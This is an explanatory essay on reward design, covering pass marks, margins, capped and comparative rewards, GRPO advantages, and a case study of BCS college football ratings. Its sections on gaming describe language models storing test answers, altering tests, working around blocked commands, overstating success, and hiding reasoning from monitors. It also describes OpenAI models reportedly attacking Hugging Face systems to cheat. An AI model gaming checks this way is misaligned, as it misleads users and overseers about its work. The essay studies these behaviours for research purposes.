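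Wu measured the benefit in two-day training runs that each left out one component. Without the ownership and score predictions, KataGo was 190 rating points weaker, so the full version would win about three games in four. The weaker version would have needed about 1.65 times as much training to match the full version's strength, the largest effect of the six components he tested. Wu removed both predictions together, so we can't tell how much the score prediction contributed alone.

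Predicting the margin helps a network learn the game but doesn't reward it for winning by more. A designer worried about inflation could therefore train the network to predict the margin and leave the margin out of the reward. Wu's experiment supports the prediction but doesn't test whether leaving the margin out prevents inflation, because KataGo's search also rewarded the score and the score couldn't be inflated anyway.

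These studies date from 2020 and 2022 and describe how particular programs behaved then. Wu's weights are a historical example and may not match the settings of current Go programs.

The margin does better as a reward in some other games. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) matched two versions of a search program for Carcassonne, a tile-laying board game, in 50 games with each version moving first. The version that maximised the score difference beat the version that counted wins, draws and losses by 48 games to 2 when it moved second, and by 45 to 4 when it moved first. This is probably because each search used only 400 simulations. In a small sample, two moves may win equally often but lead to quite different scores, so the score helps to separate them.

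*On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) reports that in the strategy video game StarCraft II, a win/loss reward worked well against easy opponents but poorly against hard ones. An agent that almost always loses learns little from another loss. But when the reward was the game's running score, the agent could keep raising it and miss its best chance to attack the enemy base. That score counts things done during the game, like the points in CoastRunners, so it isn't a margin of victory.

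### What a pass mark discards

Unlike the outcome of a Go game, which is the goal itself, a pass mark for most written work is only a proxy for quality, and it discards differences that the designer cares about.

Mathematical proofs are a good test because competitions already mark them from 0 to 7. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) collected 145 competition problems and had three language models write a proof for each. Human experts gave full marks to 81 of the 435 proofs, partial credit to 200 and no marks to 154. A rater that passes only perfect proofs would score the 200 partly correct proofs the same as the 154 that earned nothing.

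Ma and colleagues then tested how well different graders could pick out good proofs. OpenAI's o3 model wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 new problems, and experts marked all 464. For each problem, each grader chose the proof it rated highest. The best grader, ProofGrader, used the 0–7 scale, and experts gave its choices an average of 4.14. A pass/fail grader's choices averaged 2.48, only slightly better than the average proof. Choosing the best proof every time would have averaged 4.62.

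The pass/fail grader did badly partly because it couldn't break ties. If it passed five proofs, its grades didn't separate the adequate from the excellent, and the experiment took the earliest of the five. If it passed none, the experiment took the earliest of all 16. As we saw earlier, best-of-n selection with one rater uses only the ranking of the proofs, not the size of the margins, and pass/fail grades provide little of that ranking.

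However, the gap between 4.14 and 2.48 overstates the effect of the scale, because ProofGrader also used a reference solution, a marking scheme and the median of five gradings, while the simple pass/fail grader used none of these. The scale still seems to matter, since a pass/fail grader given the reference solution remained far behind.

A paper by Ma and colleagues at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference includes a proof of the fourth problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad that an expert scored 6 out of 7. The 0–7 grader also gave it 6, because the proof established the main steps and contained only a minor arithmetic slip. The pass/fail grader found one incorrect inequality and one false side claim, and failed it. That verdict is defensible if the aim is to certify proofs, but as a training reward it discards useful information, because a nearly complete proof gets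 the same mark as a blank page.

A finer scale is useful only if the rater can apply it. Without the reference solution or marking scheme, o3 gave weak proofs an average of 1.7 points more than with them. Its mark for one Putnam competition proof rose from 1 to 7 without that material. In the 20 cases where the two sets of marks differed most, 80 percent of the proofs combined polished presentation with fundamental errors. Polish was therefore a way to gain marks without better mathematics, which is inflation in the sense used here. A system trained on those marks could learn to write polished proofs that are wrong.

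### When every attempt gets the same mark

A common way to train language models on mathematics and code is *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation. Training makes an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if $A_i$ is negative. If every attempt passes, or every attempt fails, each reward equals the average, so the group contributes no learning signal.

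If each of $n$ independent attempts passes with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^n + (1-p)^n$.

| Chance that one attempt passes | Wasted groups, 4 attempts | Wasted groups, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.003% |
| 10% or 90% | 66% | 19% |
| 1% or 99% | 96% | 85% |

The waste is greatest on problems the model almost never solves, where it also has the most left to learn. More attempts help, but at a 1 percent pass rate the model usually learns nothing even from 16 attempts.

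In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) dealt with this while training a small model (4 billion parameters) to write olympiad proofs. They dropped problems on which no attempt succeeded and problems that the starting model solved at least 70 percent of the time. They tried groups of 4, 8 and 16 attempts and chose 16 because it left only 2 to 3 percent of the remaining problems without a successful attempt.

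They also used partial credit as the reward, with another language model marking each proof from 0 to 7 against a marking scheme. One scheme gives one point for an inequality, four for showing that a sequence is bounded and two for showing that it repeats. Two failed proofs can then earn different marks, and the model being trained can learn from the difference. If all 16 proofs earn zero, there is still no difference to learn from.

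The finished model scored 40 percent on a benchmark of olympiad-style proofs, far above other models of its size. Qu and colleagues also trained it to imitate proofs from a 685-billion-parameter model, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of giving partial credit instead of pass/fail marks. They also used no KL penalty, and without one, a maximum mark of 7 gives little protection against proofs that the grader overrates.

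Comparing attempts within a group also affects how strongly training rewards cheating. Suppose 15 honest attempts at a hard problem fail and one passes by exploiting the check. With a pass/fail reward, the formula gives the exploit an $A_i$ of 3.9 and each honest attempt −0.26. Training then pushes the model towards the exploit and slightly away from the honest attempts, including any that were nearly right.

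Suppose that, with partial credit, honest attempts earn 3, 4 or 5 points in equal numbers and the exploit earns 7. Partial credit still rewards cheating here, since the exploit scores highest at 2.6, but the best honest attempts now score 0.76 and also become more likely.

### Gaming a pass mark

A system can game a pass mark by barely meeting it or by corrupting the check. Both are easy to see in software, where developers often reward a model for code that passes a set of automated tests. Each test runs the code on some input and compares the output with the right answer.

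The tests cover only a sample of what the code should do. A program that recognises the tested inputs and returns stored answers can pass them all and be useless for anything else. Less blatantly, a model may write code that handles the tested cases properly but neglects the rest. Such code earns the same reward as excellent code, so the model has no reason to do more. Go programs gave away points for the same reason, but they had still achieved the goal of winning, whereas code that passes the tests may neglect the part the user wanted.

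Corrupting the check means changing the tests, finding the answer key or making the grader report success whatever the code does. A flat or bounded reward doesn't prevent this kind of large jump, because a single step takes the system from failure to the maximum reward.

Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) is a survey of recent evidence, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It describes models that store answers to tests, attack the tests, and sometimes write in their visible reasoning that they intend to fool the grader. In Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), models gave an explicit rationale in 72 percent of the hacking episodes, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

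Asking a model not to cheat has had limited effect. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that hacking occurred 80 percent of the time under a task's original instructions. The rate was also 80 percent with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95 percent with a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. The lowest rate under any wording was 70 percent.

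Blocking one way to cheat may lead a model to look for another. When Alibaba's Qwen Team blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Rogero also reports that models cheat more severely when they are stuck. Thaman found that models that didn't hack ordinary tasks might hack harder versions. This matches the arithmetic for GRPO, where an exploit is rewarded most, relative to the other attempts, when honest work keeps failing. However, that arithmetic concerns training, and Thaman tested finished models.

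### How common is it now?

Rates of gaming vary too much between settings for a single number to summarise them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, covering February and March 2026, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 percent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one coding benchmark. In June 2026, Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another benchmark. The auditor judged that 63 percent of the successful solutions had come from retrieving a known answer. The research organisation Transluce found that models in ordinary use often overstated their success or weakened the review of their work, but it classed the behaviour as severe in just under 2 percent of the coding sessions it studied.

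The benchmark figures come from tasks that had exploitable weaknesses, so they don't represent coding work in general. Cursor's figure also depends on another model's judgement. But the figures still make benchmark scores hard to interpret, because a reported success may not reflect the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

METR ran into this problem in June 2026 when it measured the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. Rogero reports that Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software, and that METR did not consider the results a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. Counting cheating as failure may understate what Sol can do, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting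 it as success credits Sol with work it didn't do.

It isn't clear that more capable models cheat more often. Cursor found that they generally did, except among OpenAI's GPT models. The benchmark study *ImpossibleBench* (2025) found the same, except among Anthropic's Claude models, while *SpecBench* (2026) found that more capable models hacked less overall. The three studies used different tasks, and a stronger model may have more ways to cheat but less need to. There is stronger evidence that exploits are becoming more sophisticated. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks. Rogero describes the attack as an apparent attempt to cheat on their assigned tests.

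Training can strengthen a model's habit of gaming the check, since an exploit that passes earns the same reward as an honest solution. Højmark and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o3 conflicting information about what people wanted and what the grading algorithm would reward. As training went on, o3 increasingly chose what the grader would reward. The habit can also arise without reinforcement learning. Rogero cites a 2018 study of models that learned to detect pneumonia from labelled chest scans. The models had partly learned to identify the hospital, because some hospitals had more pneumonia cases, and they did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals.

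Making tests harder to exploit reduces hacking, according to Rogero, but developers can seldom close every route. Some also use a second model to monitor the first model's written reasoning. This can catch cheating, but if the monitor's verdict becomes part of the training reward, the monitor becomes another rater that can be fooled, and the model may learn to hide its reasoning and keep using the exploit.

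Anthropic has had more success with *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that it is allowed to exploit the check. In the same research, models that learned to hack without permission also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. A model that has permission is following its instructions when it exploits a test, and the wider misbehaviour is less likely to develop. The method has known gaps, and it doesn't fix the flaws in the check.

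## What happened when college football used both kinds of rating?

In 2001, American college football chose its two finalists partly by averaging eight computer ratings. Four of them gave a team credit for winning by more, and four counted only wins and losses. The next year, officials removed margin of victory from all the ratings, hoping to stop teams from running up the score against an opponent who is already beaten. We can work out from the published standings how much a bigger win was worth, but it is much less clear that removing the reward changed how anyone played.

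### How the sport chose two finalists

The top division had 117 teams in 2001, and each played only about a dozen games before the finals, so most pairs of teams never met. There was no knockout tournament either. From 1998 to 2013, the Bowl Championship Series (BCS) ranked the teams, and the top two played one game for the national title. The ranking combined polls of sportswriters and coaches with computer ratings that enthusiasts, mathematicians and newspapers calculated from the season's results. Sports Illustrated (2018) counts ten computer systems over the 16 years.

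A strong college football team may win by 3 points one week and by 50, or about seven touchdowns, the next. Because teams share few opponents, the size of a win is useful evidence of how good a team is. But a coach can also increase the margin by leaving his best players on the field after the win is no longer in doubt.

Sports Illustrated's *Compute This* (2000) reported that BCS officials had not yet decided how important margin should be, although one of the ratings, the Dunkel Index, relied on it heavily. Before the 2001 season, they dropped Dunkel. They also dropped the New York Times's rating after the newspaper chose not to change its formula, the Times reported. Richard Billingsley, who had once based 40 percent of his rating on margin, removed it entirely, and Kenneth Massey made a special version of his rating without it. According to Palm's *The BCS Era*, these changes produced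 the even split.

The four ratings that still counted margin belonged to David Rothman, Herman Matthews, Jeff Sagarin and Peter Wolfe. All four gave diminishing returns for larger margins, according to The Vindicator's *Victory margin is target of BCS*. Wolfe stopped counting at 21 points, so a 50-point win earned no more than a 21-point one.

### What one touchdown could do

The BCS didn't average the ratings themselves. It first converted each one into ranks, so that the best team got a 1, the next a 2 and so on. *2001 final polls* (2002) gives the rest of the rule along with every team's ranks. For each team, the BCS dropped the best and the worst of the eight ranks and averaged the other six. It then calculated

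$$\text{total} = \text{poll average} + \text{computer average} + \frac{\text{schedule rank}}{25} + \text{losses} - \text{bonus}$$

Here the poll average is the team's average rank in the two polls, the schedule rank is 1 for the team with the hardest opponents, and the bonus rewards wins over highly placed teams. The lowest total was best, and Miami came first easily. Nebraska had $4.0 + 2.17 + 0.56 + 1 - 0.5 = 7.23$, and Colorado had $3.0 + 4.50 + 0.08 + 2 - 2.3 = 7.28$. Nebraska's total was 0.05 points lower, so it played Miami for the title.

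One place in one of the six counted ratings was worth a sixth of a point, or 0.17, so moving from fifth to fourth in a single rating would have put Colorado in the final. Suppose, for simplicity, that a rating is a team's average margin over 12 games, adjusted for its opponents. One more touchdown, with the extra point, raises that average by 7/12, or about 0.6 points. If the fourth-placed team is less than 0.6 points ahead, Colorado passes it and Colorado's total falls from 7.28 to 7.11, but if that team is a full point ahead, Colorado stays fifth and its total doesn't change.

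*Big Deal In the BCS* (Walker, 2001) reports that Colorado would have reached the final if it had beaten Oklahoma State by 17 points in October instead of 3. Rothman told Walker that "squeakers" (narrow wins) "hold you down." Other small things mattered as much. On the last weekend, Texas Christian beat Southern Mississippi 14–12. Nebraska had played Texas Christian in August, so the result moved Nebraska's schedule from 18th hardest to 14th. That was worth 0.16 points, three times the gap between Nebraska and Colorado.

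Using ranks changes what a team can gain from a large margin. A team that leads a rating by ten points gets the same rank as one that leads by a tenth of a point, so a team in first place gains nothing by extending its lead. Lower down, a bigger win helps only if it moves the team past a rival, and the team then gains a full place however narrowly it passes. The pressure to inflate margins therefore depends on how close the rivals just above are in the rating, much as a win/loss reward puts the most pressure on close contests.

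The choice of finalists worked the same way, since only the top two teams played for the title. By December, another touchdown would have made no difference to Miami but might have put Colorado in the final. But when Colorado played Oklahoma State, it wasn't in the published standings, and its coach couldn't know the margin would matter. So any team with hopes of the title had some reason to add points in every game.

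### When four raters agree

Converting ratings to ranks and dropping the extremes limits how much any one rating can affect a team's standing. It offers less protection when several ratings shift a team in the same direction. The table averages the 2001 ranks separately for the two groups.

| Team | Average rank, margin ignored | Average rank, margin counted | Official computer average |
|---|---|---|---|
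| Nebraska | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.17 |
| Colorado | 4.25 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Oregon | 2.75 | 7.00 | 4.83 |
| Florida | 8.00 | 3.50 | 5.83 |
| Texas | 9.00 | 4.25 | 6.67 |

Oregon lost only once but won about half a dozen games by less than a touchdown, while Florida lost twice but won by large margins. The BCS discarded only one of Oregon's four poor ranks, so the other three worsened its average. If we average only the four margin-free ratings, Oregon's total is 6.59, which would have put it in the final instead of Nebraska. Rosenblatt (2002), in *BCS Makes a Few Tweaks to Its Formula*, also thought there was a good chance of this.

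In the games that followed, Oregon routed Colorado, and Nebraska lost to Miami 37–14. The Oregon result fits the margin-free ratings better, since the four that counted margin had all placed Oregon below Colorado. But one game is weak evidence about which kind of rating was more accurate.

The rule for combining the ratings also mattered. The BCS discarded two of Colorado's eight ranks, including its best, a third place from Wolfe. A plain average of all eight would have given Colorado a total of 7.16 and Nebraska 7.31, sending Colorado to the final.

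### Taking the margin out

In June 2002 Mike Tranghese, who was coordinating the BCS that year, told the eight raters to stop using margin of victory or leave. Matthews and Rothman left. Sagarin and Wolfe stayed and supplied ratings without it, and the New York Times returned after agreeing to do the same, according to the Southeast Missourian's *BCS mixes change into bowl formula*. Rosenblatt says the change was meant to keep teams from running up scores to improve their standing.

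Officials never claimed that margin was uninformative. Associated Press' *Throw Out The Scores?* reports that the BCS didn't dispute Sagarin's 2010 complaint that "You're throwing away information." Its executive director, Bill Hancock, said the commissioners had decided that using margin would harm sportsmanship too much.

Sagarin's figures from that season show how much the choice could matter. His rating without scores ranked Auburn first and Boise State 13th, while his rating with scores ranked Auburn 15th and Boise State fifth. Auburn had won several close games against a strong schedule, while Boise State had won by large margins against a weak one. Sagarin preferred to merge the two ratings, which put Auburn sixth and Boise State seventh. He argued that each rating corrected the other, so the merged one didn't overrate teams for blowouts against weak opponents or underrate them for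 narrow wins against strong ones.

When the BCS announced that it would drop margin of victory, Massey predicted that schedule strength would dominate the ratings (Stewart 2002, *BCS Changes Bad for VT and the Big East*). He said a team's rating would fall just for playing a weak opponent, even if it won 56–0. He also said that the 1999 Virginia Tech team, which won nine of its 11 games by at least 20 points, would not have reached the final under the new rule.

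Both men argued from how ratings work and from particular teams rather than from a count of how many results each version predicted. They also differed about the goal. Massey thought that an accurate rating needed scores, but he told the Associated Press in 2010 that leaving them out was a little truer to the real goal of sport, which is to win. A narrow win should count in full if the BCS wanted the two teams with the best seasons, but if it wanted the two strongest teams, it had given up useful evidence by ignoring the margin.

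A lower cap might have kept much of that evidence. Stewart favoured counting margins only up to 15 or 20 points and publicising the limit widely. He cites a newspaper report that someone had suggested such a cap and Tranghese had rejected it. Wolfe's rating already capped margins at 21 points, so removing margin took away credit only for those first 21 points, which are probably better evidence of a team's strength than the next 21. Under any cap, a team below the limit still has a reason to score again, and a coach who hasn't heard of the limit might keep trying to score well past it.

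The BCS changed other things at the same time, so we can't attribute later standings to the removal of margin of victory alone. In 2000, it dropped only each team's worst computer rank and averaged the other seven (Clemson Tigers, 2000). It used the two-sided rule in 2001, then went back to dropping only the worst, this time from seven ratings (National Football Foundation, *2002 Bowl Championship Series Standings*, 2002). In 2004, it used six ratings and again dropped each team's best and worst. First place in a rating earned 25 points, second place 24, and so on (The Spokesman-Review, *BCS standings*).

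### Nobody checked the formulas

For eleven years, Sagarin supplied the BCS with a rating called Elo Chess, which he described as ignoring the score. He then published a new rating called Pure Elo with the same description, while the old column was renamed Elo Score and labelled as based on scores. CBS Sports concluded that the rating used by the BCS had included margin all along.

CBS Sports compared the rankings that the formulas produced. Elo Chess had placed only two teams from the division below in its top 60, the higher of them 38th, and the same was still true of Elo Score. Pure Elo put seven such teams in its top 25, one of them fourth. Sagarin replied that Elo Score was a different formula from Elo Chess and that he had never used scores in his official BCS ratings since the 2002 order. CBS Sports called its own evidence anecdotal and said only inspecting the formulas could settle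 the question.

The BCS had never made such an inspection. Yahoo Sports reports that nobody at the BCS double-checked the weekly rankings and that only one of the six raters, Wes Colley, had made his formula fully public. Outsiders could recalculate Colley's ratings, and CBS Sports found an error or two in them. The BCS had to trust the other five raters' descriptions of their own work.

Some human raters had conflicts of interest. Kotchen found that coaches ranked teams more favourably when those teams' success would bring money to the coach's own school. An extra payoff of between $3.3 million and $5 million corresponded to a ranking about one place higher on a coach's ballot.

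### Did a bigger win pay in the polls?

The formula included two polls as well as the computer ratings. In 2001, moving one place in one of the polls changed a team's total by half a point, three times as much as moving one place in a counted computer rating. If large wins impressed voters, removing margin from the computer ratings left the larger incentive to run up scores in place. Roy Kramer, a senior conference official, told the New York Times in 2001 that he thought big scores had influenced the polls more than the computers. One reason Tranghese gave for rejecting a cap was that margin would still count in the polls. Stewart predicted that coaches would run up scores at least as much as before, because impressing voters was now the only way to make up for a weak schedule.

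*Whoa, Nellie! Empirical Tests of College Football's Conventional Wisdom* (Logan, 2007) is the best test of whether voters did reward large wins. Logan collected every weekly Associated Press poll of sportswriters for 25 leading teams from the 1980 season through 2004, covering more than 6,000 games. Each voter gives 25 points to their first-ranked team, 24 to the second and so on. Logan measured how a team's points changed each week and estimated how much of the change was associated with winning, the opponent's strength and the margin.

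He found no detectable benefit to winning by more than 17 points rather than by less. A loss by more than 17 took away about 20 percent more points than an ordinary loss. He concluded that teams had little incentive to run up the score.

That conclusion is slightly stronger than his results support. When Logan allowed for some teams and seasons being habitually overrated or underrated, large wins did bring an advantage. He discounts this because the advantage disappeared when he used the exact point difference instead of the 17-point line. But that version also gave an odd result, in which teams appeared to lose poll points for beating strong opponents heavily. Voters may also judge a score against what they expected, so a favourite expected to win by 30 may need a big win just to keep its place. An opponent's record captures that expectation only roughly. Logan also couldn't study the coaches'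 poll, because its ballots were secret until 2005. His study makes a large average reward for running up the score unlikely, but a small reward, or one limited to a few title contenders, remains possible.

Coaches still believed that winning by more would help them in the rankings. Logan quotes Mack Brown of Texas saying in 2002 that his team would have dropped in the polls if it had beaten Tulane 7–6 instead of 49–0. Phillip Fulmer of Tennessee welcomed the removal of margin from the computer rankings that year, but later said that the rankings still pushed coaches to make their teams look as dominant as possible. In another season, Florida kicked a field goal with 25 seconds left to extend its lead from 20 points to 23. The Sports Economist's *College Coaches Running up the Score* quotes a columnist who noted that Florida then gained points in both polls, though winning teams usually do.

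No study appears to have tested whether lopsided scores became rarer after 2002. Salaga found that games within individual conferences had grown closer over time, but was testing the effects of changes in the sport's business structure, not of the new rating rule. A proper test might look at teams leading by three touchdowns in the last quarter and compare how often title contenders and other teams kept scoring before and after the rule changed. Without such a test, we don't know whether the BCS's new rule improved sportsmanship.

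### How far the comparison with AI goes

A developer who combines several raters can easily repeat the BCS's mistake. Removing margin from one reward model does little if another rater, such as a language-model judge, still scores more impressive-looking wins higher. The developer also needs to check what each rater responds to, because its description may be wrong. This is easier than it was for the BCS, since a developer can give a rater two outputs that differ only in margin and compare the scores.

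Running up the score in football differs from gaming a language model's reward because the extra touchdowns are real. A late touchdown against a beaten team counts as inflation only because the team is no better for it, and much of the officials' objection was that it humiliated the opponent. A language model that fools its grader may have produced nothing of value. The BCS gave up accuracy for sportsmanship, so a developer can't use its decision to judge how much accuracy to give up for protection against fake results.

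Coaches also respond to incentives differently from a model in training. They acted on what they thought voters wanted, and Logan's results suggest that they may have been wrong for years. Reinforcement learning would not strengthen a behavior that earned no extra reward. But a coach sees only about a dozen results a year and can hardly tell how one touchdown affected his ranking. A training run may score many thousands of attempts, enough for a model to learn to exploit a reward for margin that no coach would notice. Even if someone showed that football scores stayed the same after 2002, a model trained on a similar panel might still respond to the change.

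## Do capped and comparative rewards reduce gaming in language models?

Nobody could replay the 2001 football season under a different formula. A developer, however, can train the same language model twice against the same rater and change only how the rater's score becomes a reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, did this with a reward model trained on preference data. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

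In their method, *Preference As Reward*, the starting model answers the same prompt as the policy. The reward model scores both answers, and the policy earns

$$R(y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y_{\text{ref}}))}}$$

where $y_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's answer. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that the policy's answer would beat the reference answer in a vote, so the reward can't exceed 1. Fu and colleagues averaged it over ten reference answers per prompt, though one worked about as well. As with any logistic reward, the pressure to inflate is greatest when the two are level, which is where training begins.

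### The test against raw scores

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, on about 33,000 examples. They compared their reward with the raw score and with seven other remedies. After one pass through the data, DeepSeek-V3, a language model serving as the held-out rater, compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The table shows how often each policy won, corrected for length. A policy no better than the starting model would win 50 percent of the time.

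| Reward | What it does | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Uses the reward model's score unchanged | 0.1% |
| Meanstd | Subtracts the running average and divides by the running spread | 0.03% |
| Clip | Cuts scores off one standard deviation from the average | 0% |
| Minmax | Rescales scores to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% |
| LSC | Takes the log-sigmoid of the lead over a strong reference answer | 47.6% |
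| Preference As Reward | Takes the logistic function of the lead over the starting model | 70.8% |
| WARM | Averages the weights of five reward models | 60.7% |
| ODIN | Trains the reward model to separate quality from length | 0% |
| Reg | Adds a penalty term to the reward model's training | 0% |

Training on the raw score produced a model that lost 99.9% of its comparisons with the model it started from. One of its answers was a nearly meaningless string of aerospace terms. Another discussed Caribbean travel at length but left out the price comparison with Las Vegas that the user asked for. The policy trained with ODIN, a method meant to remove the reward for length, wrote the longest answers, about four times as long as the starting model's.

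Centring the score wasn't enough. Meanstd, which measures each score from the running average but doesn't limit the reward, did no better than the raw score. A cap wasn't always enough either. Clip has one and lost every comparison, probably because its ceiling rises with the average as the policy finds higher-scoring answers. When Fu and colleagues instead put a fixed ceiling on the raw score, hacking fell. Preference As Reward also has a fixed ceiling, because it measures every answer's lead from the same starting model.

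Where the reward is steepest also matters. Fu and colleagues tried a logistic curve that was three times as steep as the one in Preference As Reward and centred on a lead of 3 points. The reward still lay between 0 and 1, but the policy learned slowly at first and later began to hack. This curve gives about 90 percent of its reward for moving from 2 to 4 points ahead, whereas Preference As Reward gives about 10 percent for the same move.

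The reward model's scores were unreliable in that range. Fu and colleagues compared its predicted chance of beating the reference with DeepSeek-V3's verdicts. The two matched fairly well up to a predicted chance of about 80 percent, but above that, higher predictions were a poor guide to how often the policy actually won. By the Bradley-Terry formula, 80 percent corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points. At that lead, the pressure under Preference As Reward is still 0.16, nearly two-thirds of its starting value. The reward flattens in roughly the right region, but the formula doesn't identify the point where a particular rater stops being reliable.

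### How much the cap explains

These runs used a very weak KL penalty, with $\tau = 0.005$. In the earlier example, two equally good answers had different margins, one of 4 and the other inflated to 6. At this $\tau$, the best possible policy under a logistic reward would still favour the inflated answer by about 22 to 1. The cap must therefore have worked by slowing the approach to that policy, so that training ended before reaching it.

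The longer runs fit this reading. Over a second pass through the data, the win rates of Minmax and WARM fell, while that of Preference As Reward held up. Fu and colleagues conclude that their method delays reward hacking, but they found that it only slightly improved the win rate of the best version saved during training. A developer who stopped raw-score training at the right moment could therefore do nearly as well. In practice, their method gives the developer a longer period in which to stop and makes that period easier to spot, because the reward levels off while the win rate is still high.

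A stronger KL penalty also helped. Raising $\tau$ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the policy's raw score but increased its judged win rate. The benchmark comparison has no raw-score run with a strong penalty, so it can't show whether Preference As Reward beats a well-chosen penalty.

Some of the damage that the cap prevented came from unstable training rather than gaming. Fu and colleagues trained these policies with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which uses a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward an answer will receive. PPO reinforces answers that receive more than the critic predicted. Very large rewards can make the critic's predictions unstable, and bad predictions lead to bad updates of the policy.

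Both problems appear in their training runs on a second dataset with the 8-billion-parameter model Llama3.1-8B. Under the raw score, the reward rose while the win rate fell between about 1,600 and 2,500 steps, which is gaming. Then the reward and the win rate both collapsed. This looks like a training failure, because a policy that is successfully gaming its reward doesn't lose that reward. Preference As Reward kept the win rate above 60 percent throughout. A larger Gemma model also collapsed under the raw score, but Qwen3-4B-Base did not, and the cap made little difference for it.

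Fu and colleagues also prove that a bounded reward limits the variance of what the critic has to predict. The limit is $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. With their $\gamma$ of 0.999, the limit is one million, which is too loose to explain much. Their plots, which show smaller and steadier critic errors under the cap, are better evidence.

Two of the paper's authors compared 200 pairs of answers from a Preference As Reward run. One preferred the policy's answer 70 percent of the time and the other 71.5 percent, close to the language-model judge's 68.5 percent. They didn't judge any policies trained on raw scores, so the evidence for a gap between the two rewards comes from language-model judges.

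### How GRPO can undo a cap

The benefit was less consistent under GRPO, which has no critic. On Llama3.1-8B, the final win rate was about 62 percent with Preference As Reward and 52 percent with the raw score, although both rates had fallen during training. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the win rate was slightly higher with the raw score, at 84 percent, than with Preference As Reward, at 81 percent. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from the preference pairs without a separate reward model, reached about 74 percent on Llama3.1-8B.

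Fu and colleagues take the smaller effect as support for their view that the cap helps mainly by steadying the critic. Another possible reason is how GRPO calculates $A_i$, which sets how strongly training reinforces an attempt. $A_i$ is the attempt's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, $s$.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that adding a constant to all rewards or multiplying them by a positive number leaves $A_i$ unchanged. Four answers with scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 therefore get the same $A_i$ values (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34) as answers with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. A difference of 0.03 may be only rater error, but training pushes the policy as hard as it would for a difference of 3.

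The same division can restore the incentive that a smooth cap removed. Suppose four answers all far exceed the reference. The table shows $A_i$ under the raw score, the logistic reward, and a pass mark of 5.5.

| Lead | Logistic reward | $A_i$, raw score | $A_i$, logistic | $A_i$, pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | −1.34 | −1.64 | −1 |
| 5 | 0.993 | −0.45 | 0.05 | −1 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 1 |
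| 7 | 0.999 | 1.34 | 0.91 | 1 |

Before the division, raising the lead from 4 to 7 adds 3 points under the raw score but only 0.017 under the logistic reward. After the division, the gap between the best and worst answers is 2.68 under the raw score and 2.56 under the logistic reward, so the cap hardly reduces it. The logistic reward still keeps some of its curve, since a lead of 7 beats a lead of 6 by only 0.23, compared with 0.89 under the raw score.

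A hard cap works better. With a cap at 3, all four answers earn 3 and the group has no effect on training. But if one answer had scored 2.99, its $A_i$ would be −1.73, the same as if it had scored zero. Fu and colleagues' version of GRPO adds a small constant to $s$, which prevents this only when $s$ is about as small as the constant.

GRPO also removes the scale of a pass/fail reward, so a pass worth 100 points trains the model exactly as a pass worth one point does. The choice between a pass mark and a continuous score therefore mainly affects how the update is divided among the attempts and how often a group gives the model nothing to learn from because every attempt got the same reward.

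In groups of two, $A_i$ depends only on which answer gets the higher reward. The average lies halfway between the two rewards, so each reward is half the gap away from it. The standard deviation is also half the gap, so $A_i$ is 1 for the better answer and −1 for the worse one. Replacing the raw score with a logistic reward, or any other reward that keeps the same order, therefore doesn't change $A_i$.

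Suppose there are two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and the rater always scores one of them 0.01 points higher. With ordinary KL-penalised training and $\tau = 0.04$, the best policy gives the favoured answer 56 percent of the time. With GRPO in groups of two and a penalty constant of 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun cite as the default in a widely used training library, their equations give 98 percent. Even if the favoured answer started with a probability of one in a thousand, it would settle at about 96 percent, provided training found it. The effect is smaller when the rater is inconsistent. If it favours the answer in only 60 percent of comparisons, the answer's guaranteed minimum share falls to 80 percent.

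Developers can also leave out the division. Vojnovic and Yun show that the reward part of GRPO then matches the ordinary recipe, so a cap has an effect again. In the table's example, the logistic values would lie between −0.011 and 0.006.

### The same rater, turned into win rates

The effect of this division is easier to see in image generation. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator, FLUX.1-dev, on groups of eight images per prompt. When they used the reward model HPSv2, the colours became oversaturated and image quality began to collapse at around step 160, although the reward kept rising. With another reward model, UnifiedReward, the images gradually became unnaturally dark.

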